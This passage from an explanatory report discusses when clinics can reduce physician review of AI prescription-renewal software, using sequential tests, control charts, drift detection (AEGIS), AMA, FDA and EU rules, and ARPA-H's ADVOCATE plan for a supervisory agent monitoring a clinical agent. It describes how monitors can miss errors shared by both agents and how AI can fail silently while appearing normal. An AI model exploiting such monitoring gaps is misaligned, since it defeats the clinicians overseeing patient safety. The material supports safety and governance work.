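The clinics might be tempted to look at the audit after every 600 cases and reduce review the first time the software passes. This makes a wrong decision more likely. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 5 per 1,000, so the software ought to fail. At any single look it has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, but every look gives it another chance. Over five looks, the chance of passing at least once is about 10%. (It isn't 25%, because each look includes all the earlier cases, so the results tend to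 agree.)

A *sequential test* corrects for this by making the early looks stricter:

| Cases audited so far | Errors allowed if each look stands alone | Errors allowed in a sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | Too early to pass |
| 1,200 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,800 | 3 | 1 |
| 2,400 | 6 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that unsafe software passes at some look | About 10% | Under 5% |

In the right-hand column, the first four looks together use less than one percentage point of the allowed 5%, which leaves the final limit unchanged. Drug trials often use a similar scheme, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. Very good software, with a true error rate of 0.5 per 1,000, would still have about a 55% chance of passing early, at 1,200 cases.

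The clinics should decide in advance when they will look at the data, or use a method that allows for unplanned looks. They can accept weaker evidence for restoring supervision than for reducing it, because a mistaken return to full review takes some of physicians' time, whereas a mistaken reduction can injure patients.

### Control charts after the change

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that chance variation should rarely cross. Once physicians review one renewal in five, they see 800 a month. If they normally stop 3% of these, the chart would centre on 24 stops a month. The usual limits, three standard deviations either side, would allow 10 to 38 stops. Fewer than 10 might mean that physicians had become complacent, and more than 38 might mean that the software had got worse.

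Audited errors need a separate chart. If the auditors check 1,000 recommendations a month and normally find two errors, the usual upper limit is about six, so seven errors would set off an alarm. This chart can miss smaller changes for a long time. A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding them. Each month, the clinics would add the new errors to a running total, subtract three, and reset the total to zero if it became negative. An alarm would sound when the total reached five. With 4, 5, 3 and 5 errors in successive months, the total goes 1, 3, 3, 5, so the alarm sounds in the fourth month, even though no month had the seven errors needed to set off an alarm on the first chart.

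If the error rate doubled, the ordinary chart would take nine months on average to detect this, and the CUSUM about five. Each would give a false alarm less than once in 15 years. Even five months is slow, since the software would have made about 40 extra wrong recommendations by then. Charts can detect gradual decline, but the clinics also need rules that take effect as soon as something important changes.

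Auditing at this rate takes a lot of staff time. At a minute per case, reducing review from 4,000 cases to 800 saves about 53 hours a month. If each audit takes three minutes, 1,000 audits take 50 hours. The clinics were already doing the audits during the trial, so their workload does fall, but compared with full review and no audit they save only about three hours a month. They could audit fewer cases after a few good quarters, although a deterioration would then take longer to find.

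### What should restore full supervision

| Trigger | What returns to full review | What allows lighter review again |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm that the software may have caused | Everything, the same day | An outside reviewer finds the cause, and the clinics show that they have fixed it |
| A new model version | Everything | The new version meets the written rule |
| A new clinic, drug or patient group | The new cases | Enough audited cases from that group |
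| Drift in the data | The affected cases, or everything if the cause is unclear | An audit shows that errors have not increased |

When there is a signal of harm in one subgroup of patients, restoring supervision for that subgroup alone can be enough. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a trial design in which researchers analyse results periodically and stop using an algorithm in any subgroup where they see such a signal. Those patients return to standard care while the developers retrain the algorithm on new data, and the trial continues for everyone else. A clinic could take the less drastic step of keeping the algorithm in use for that subgroup under full review.

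Clinics will most want to waive the trigger for new model versions, because vendors may release them every few months. Minor updates, as defined in the rule, could go through a shorter process, such as a month of full review and a smaller audit, but a new underlying language model should go through the full process.

Waiting for reports of harm would miss a gradual decline in performance. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, point out that regulators designed conventional surveillance around distinct, reportable events, whereas clinical AI may slowly become less reliable as data, patients and working practices change. They call this silent failure, in which a system becomes less useful while appearing to work normally.

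The clinics must also be able to restore full review at short notice, which would take back the 53 hours a month that they saved. If they have filled those hours with appointments, they won't be able to follow their rule, and the safe course after an alarm would be to switch the software off. That would take even more staff time, because clinicians would have to handle every request by hand. The rule should therefore specify who would do the extra work and how quickly they could start.

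### AEGIS and the approval of new versions

In *AEGIS* (*npj Digital Medicine*, October 2026), researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden propose a more formal way to handle model updates and drift. They describe an infrastructure in which one module takes in new data and retrains the model, another monitors the model, and a third applies preset rules to decide what happens next.

The rules place each new version in one of four categories: approve, approve with conditions, send for clinical review, or reject. A separate alarm covers the version already in use. Separating these two judgments is the most useful part of the design, because a bad update is only one of the risks. If an update fails, the clinic can carry on as before as long as the current version is sound, but if the alarm is also on, patients are relying on a doubtful model with no replacement ready. For renewal software,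 that would be a reason to return to full review or stop using the software.

The researchers tested the system on a model that predicts sepsis and another that outlines brain tumours on scans. Together, the tests produced all four decisions and the combination of rejection and alarm. On real data from different sites, the drift detector's ROC-AUC rose from 0.82 to 1.00. This measure is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to data with drift than to data without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.00 is perfect separation. The detector triggered reliably with batches of around 500 patients and gave no false alarms.

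If renewal data behaved the same way, the invented clinics would collect a batch of 500 in about three working days. A batch of patients over 85, who make up 4% of the total, would take about three months. But a renewal request is very different from an intensive care record, so the clinics would have to measure the batch size they need themselves.

The detector checks only for *covariate shift*, a change in the kind of cases that arrive, such as an increase in older patients. It doesn't check for *concept drift*, in which the cases stay the same but the right answer changes. If a new study shows that two common drugs are dangerous together, the requests will look the same as before, and the software will keep approving them. An audit could find this if the auditors know about the study.

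*AEGIS* presents the work as a proof of concept with illustrative models. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, the system supports decisions but does not approve anything, and manufacturers and regulators keep their usual responsibilities. The system's decisions are about versions of a model and do not determine how closely clinicians should watch it. To decide that, a clinic would still need to plant errors and measure workload.

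### What the American Medical Association asks

On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". According to Kallur's summary in the *National Law Review*, clinicians should ask four questions: what the AI does; what evidence shows it can do this, and what happens if it fails; what it may do, and under whose oversight; and who is accountable. The evidence should be stronger where failure would be worse. The AMA wants clinicians to revisit the questions about evidence and oversight often.

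This fits the written rule well because it treats lighter supervision as something a system can lose. But KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care Could Shape Public Trust* (2026) notes that the framework sets no requirements for physicians or developers. A clinic that followed it could still have to decide for itself how many errors are too many.

The AMA's position has also moved. The AMA says its House of Delegates adopted policies in June that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". The October framework allows authority and oversight to change as evidence accumulates. These positions are compatible if physicians keep the important decisions, but it is hard to describe AI as assistive when it handles a renewal that no physician sees.

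A resolution submitted to the AMA in April 2026 was more specific about frequency, proposing weekly, biweekly or monthly meetings to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations. That might work for a ward, but the invented clinics would have 4,000 patients to discuss every month. Reviewing a random sample and every case of harm would be more practical.

State medical boards may soon have their own advice. KFF reports that their national federation convened a group in early October to consider AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no direct physician supervision. The group's recommendations will not be binding either. However, at least five states passed laws in 2026 that restrict AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed person to provide therapy. In those states, a clinic may not be able to reduce supervision of a chatbot like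 Therabot, even if trial results are good.

### FDA and EU rules

In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI device can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes particular future changes and how the manufacturer will test and introduce them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. Yang and colleagues call this an important advance but think it suits planned, limited changes better than unexpected shifts in the behaviour of systems built on large general-purpose models.

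Manufacturers propose criteria for their own device and the FDA reviews them, rather than setting one acceptable error rate for all such plans. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, lists the threshold at which a change requires fresh approval among the unresolved questions. These plans deal with changes to the device, so they may not cover a clinic that moves from checking every renewal to checking one in five without changing the software.

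The FDA is still developing its approach to AI that acts on patients by itself. It is working with ADVOCATE, a federal research programme, on a regulatory framework for AI that deals directly with patients.

The EU's AI Act treats many clinical systems as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, maximum workload or acceptable number of errors, so a system with a stop button can meet part of the requirement even if its supervisor seldom notices when to use it.

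These duties do not yet apply to AI in most medical devices. The Act, as passed in 2024, would apply them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028 at the latest.

None of these bodies gives clinics a number to use. Yang and colleagues list unclear thresholds for autonomy among the gaps in current governance. Utah's requirement of 95% agreement for its acne software is a rare official figure, but it isn't a limit on harm. Regulators have good reason to avoid a universal number, since a late refill and a missed heart attack need different limits. They could still require each clinic or manufacturer to choose its limits before the study and publish them.

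### ADVOCATE and software that supervises software

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, is funding an attempt to have software do much of the supervision. Its *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) calls for two systems. A clinical agent would care for patients with heart failure or a recent heart attack between visits, and could change some of their prescriptions. A supervisory agent would check the clinical agent's outputs as they appeared and either let them proceed or send them to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisory agent would trigger a hard stop and switch it to a safe mode.

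The stated aim is to move beyond the current practice of having clinicians review and approve outputs before treatment. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says more automation is preferred for both agents. It does not require a particular formal method for showing safety and leaves applicants to propose one.

ARPA-H has since chosen Stanford University to build the supervisory agent. Stanford's design has three stages, each using more computing power than the last. It first filters out unusual cases, then applies fixed rules, and finally has an auditing agent investigate each claim and explain its verdict. Three companies are building competing clinical agents. One, Updoc, plans to check every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect.

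The evaluation will start with simulated patients, then move to real or simulated patients with health records and comparisons with cardiologists. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will assess the results independently. Kaiser Permanente plans silent running and randomised trials, and Duke University will test the agents across five health systems. In the final phase, health systems will randomise patients to the agents or usual care and count hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and other serious adverse events. They will also assess how well the supervisory agent monitors the clinical one.

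This is a much stronger plan than relying on agreement rates, and it includes outcomes that matter to patients. But comparing both agents with usual care can't show how much the supervisory agent contributes.

Planted errors would help to measure this. A software supervisor can review thousands without tiring, so researchers could estimate its detection rate far more precisely than a physician's. The difficult errors would be those that mislead both agents, which could well happen because the programme expects teams to build on existing large models. Suppose the clinical agent errs in 1% of its actions. If the supervisory agent misses one error in ten, 1 action in 1,000 is wrong and goes through. If it misses half because both agents tend to miss the same kinds of error, 5 in 1,000 do. The test set should therefore include errors that human auditors have found in the clinical agent's real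 work.
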